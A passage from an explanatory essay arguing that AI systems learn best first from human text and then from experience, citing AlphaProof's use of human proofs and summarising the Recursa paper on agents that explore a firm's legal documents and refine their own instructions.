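Silver and Sutton's own example of learning from experience also began with human data. DeepMind's AlphaProof, a program that proves theorems in a formal language, started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written over many years. It then generated another 100 million through reinforcement learning. Experience supplied a thousand times as many proofs as people did, which supports the prediction that it will become the main source of data. But without the human proofs, the program would at first have had very little chance of proving anything interesting.

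In principle, a learner could reach human-level capability without human text. Evolution produced human intelligence without any, although it took hundreds of millions of years. In practice, text gives a learner its first successes, as the experiments on models that never earned a reward showed. It also saves the learner from repeating experiments that people have already done, some of which took decades.

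The two approaches therefore work best in sequence, with systems learning first from text to reach the frontier and then from experience to go beyond it. The mathematical results of 2026 came from systems trained in roughly this way. Ineffable Intelligence would refute this view if it built a broadly capable agent with no human text and at a reasonable cost. Such an agent would be a much more important counterexample to Lenat's fourth premise than Go.

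### Agents in unfamiliar workplaces

Even a model that can prove new theorems lacks basic information when it starts work in an unfamiliar company or codebase, such as where the documents are, what the abbreviations mean and which customs the staff follow. This information is unpublished, so the model can't have learned it in pretraining and has to explore before it can do anything useful.

*Recursa* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for this situation and tested on legal work that depends on a firm's own documents. The paper distinguishes a knowledge gap, in which the agent lacks the facts, from a behaviour gap, in which it has the facts but uses them wrongly. An agent with a behaviour gap might find all the relevant contracts and then cite the wrong ones in its answer.

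Recursa starts by sending many agents to read different parts of the collection. They write summaries with links to the sources, note what the collection doesn't cover, and practise on tasks they make up from the documents. The system then attempts real training tasks and gets feedback. When it fails, it works out why and edits its written instructions, but never the underlying model. It keeps an edit only if the edit fixes failures without breaking tasks that already worked.

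The share of new tasks that passed every check rose from 30 to 55 per cent with one model and from 35 to 46 per cent with another. The initial reading mainly made each attempt more efficient, while most of the extra successes came from practice with feedback. Reading was still quick and useful from the start because the models already understood ordinary English and a good deal of law. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected this of a machine with enough common knowledge. But much of what the agents learned concerned one collection of documents and one set of expectations, so they would probably have to explore again at the next firm.
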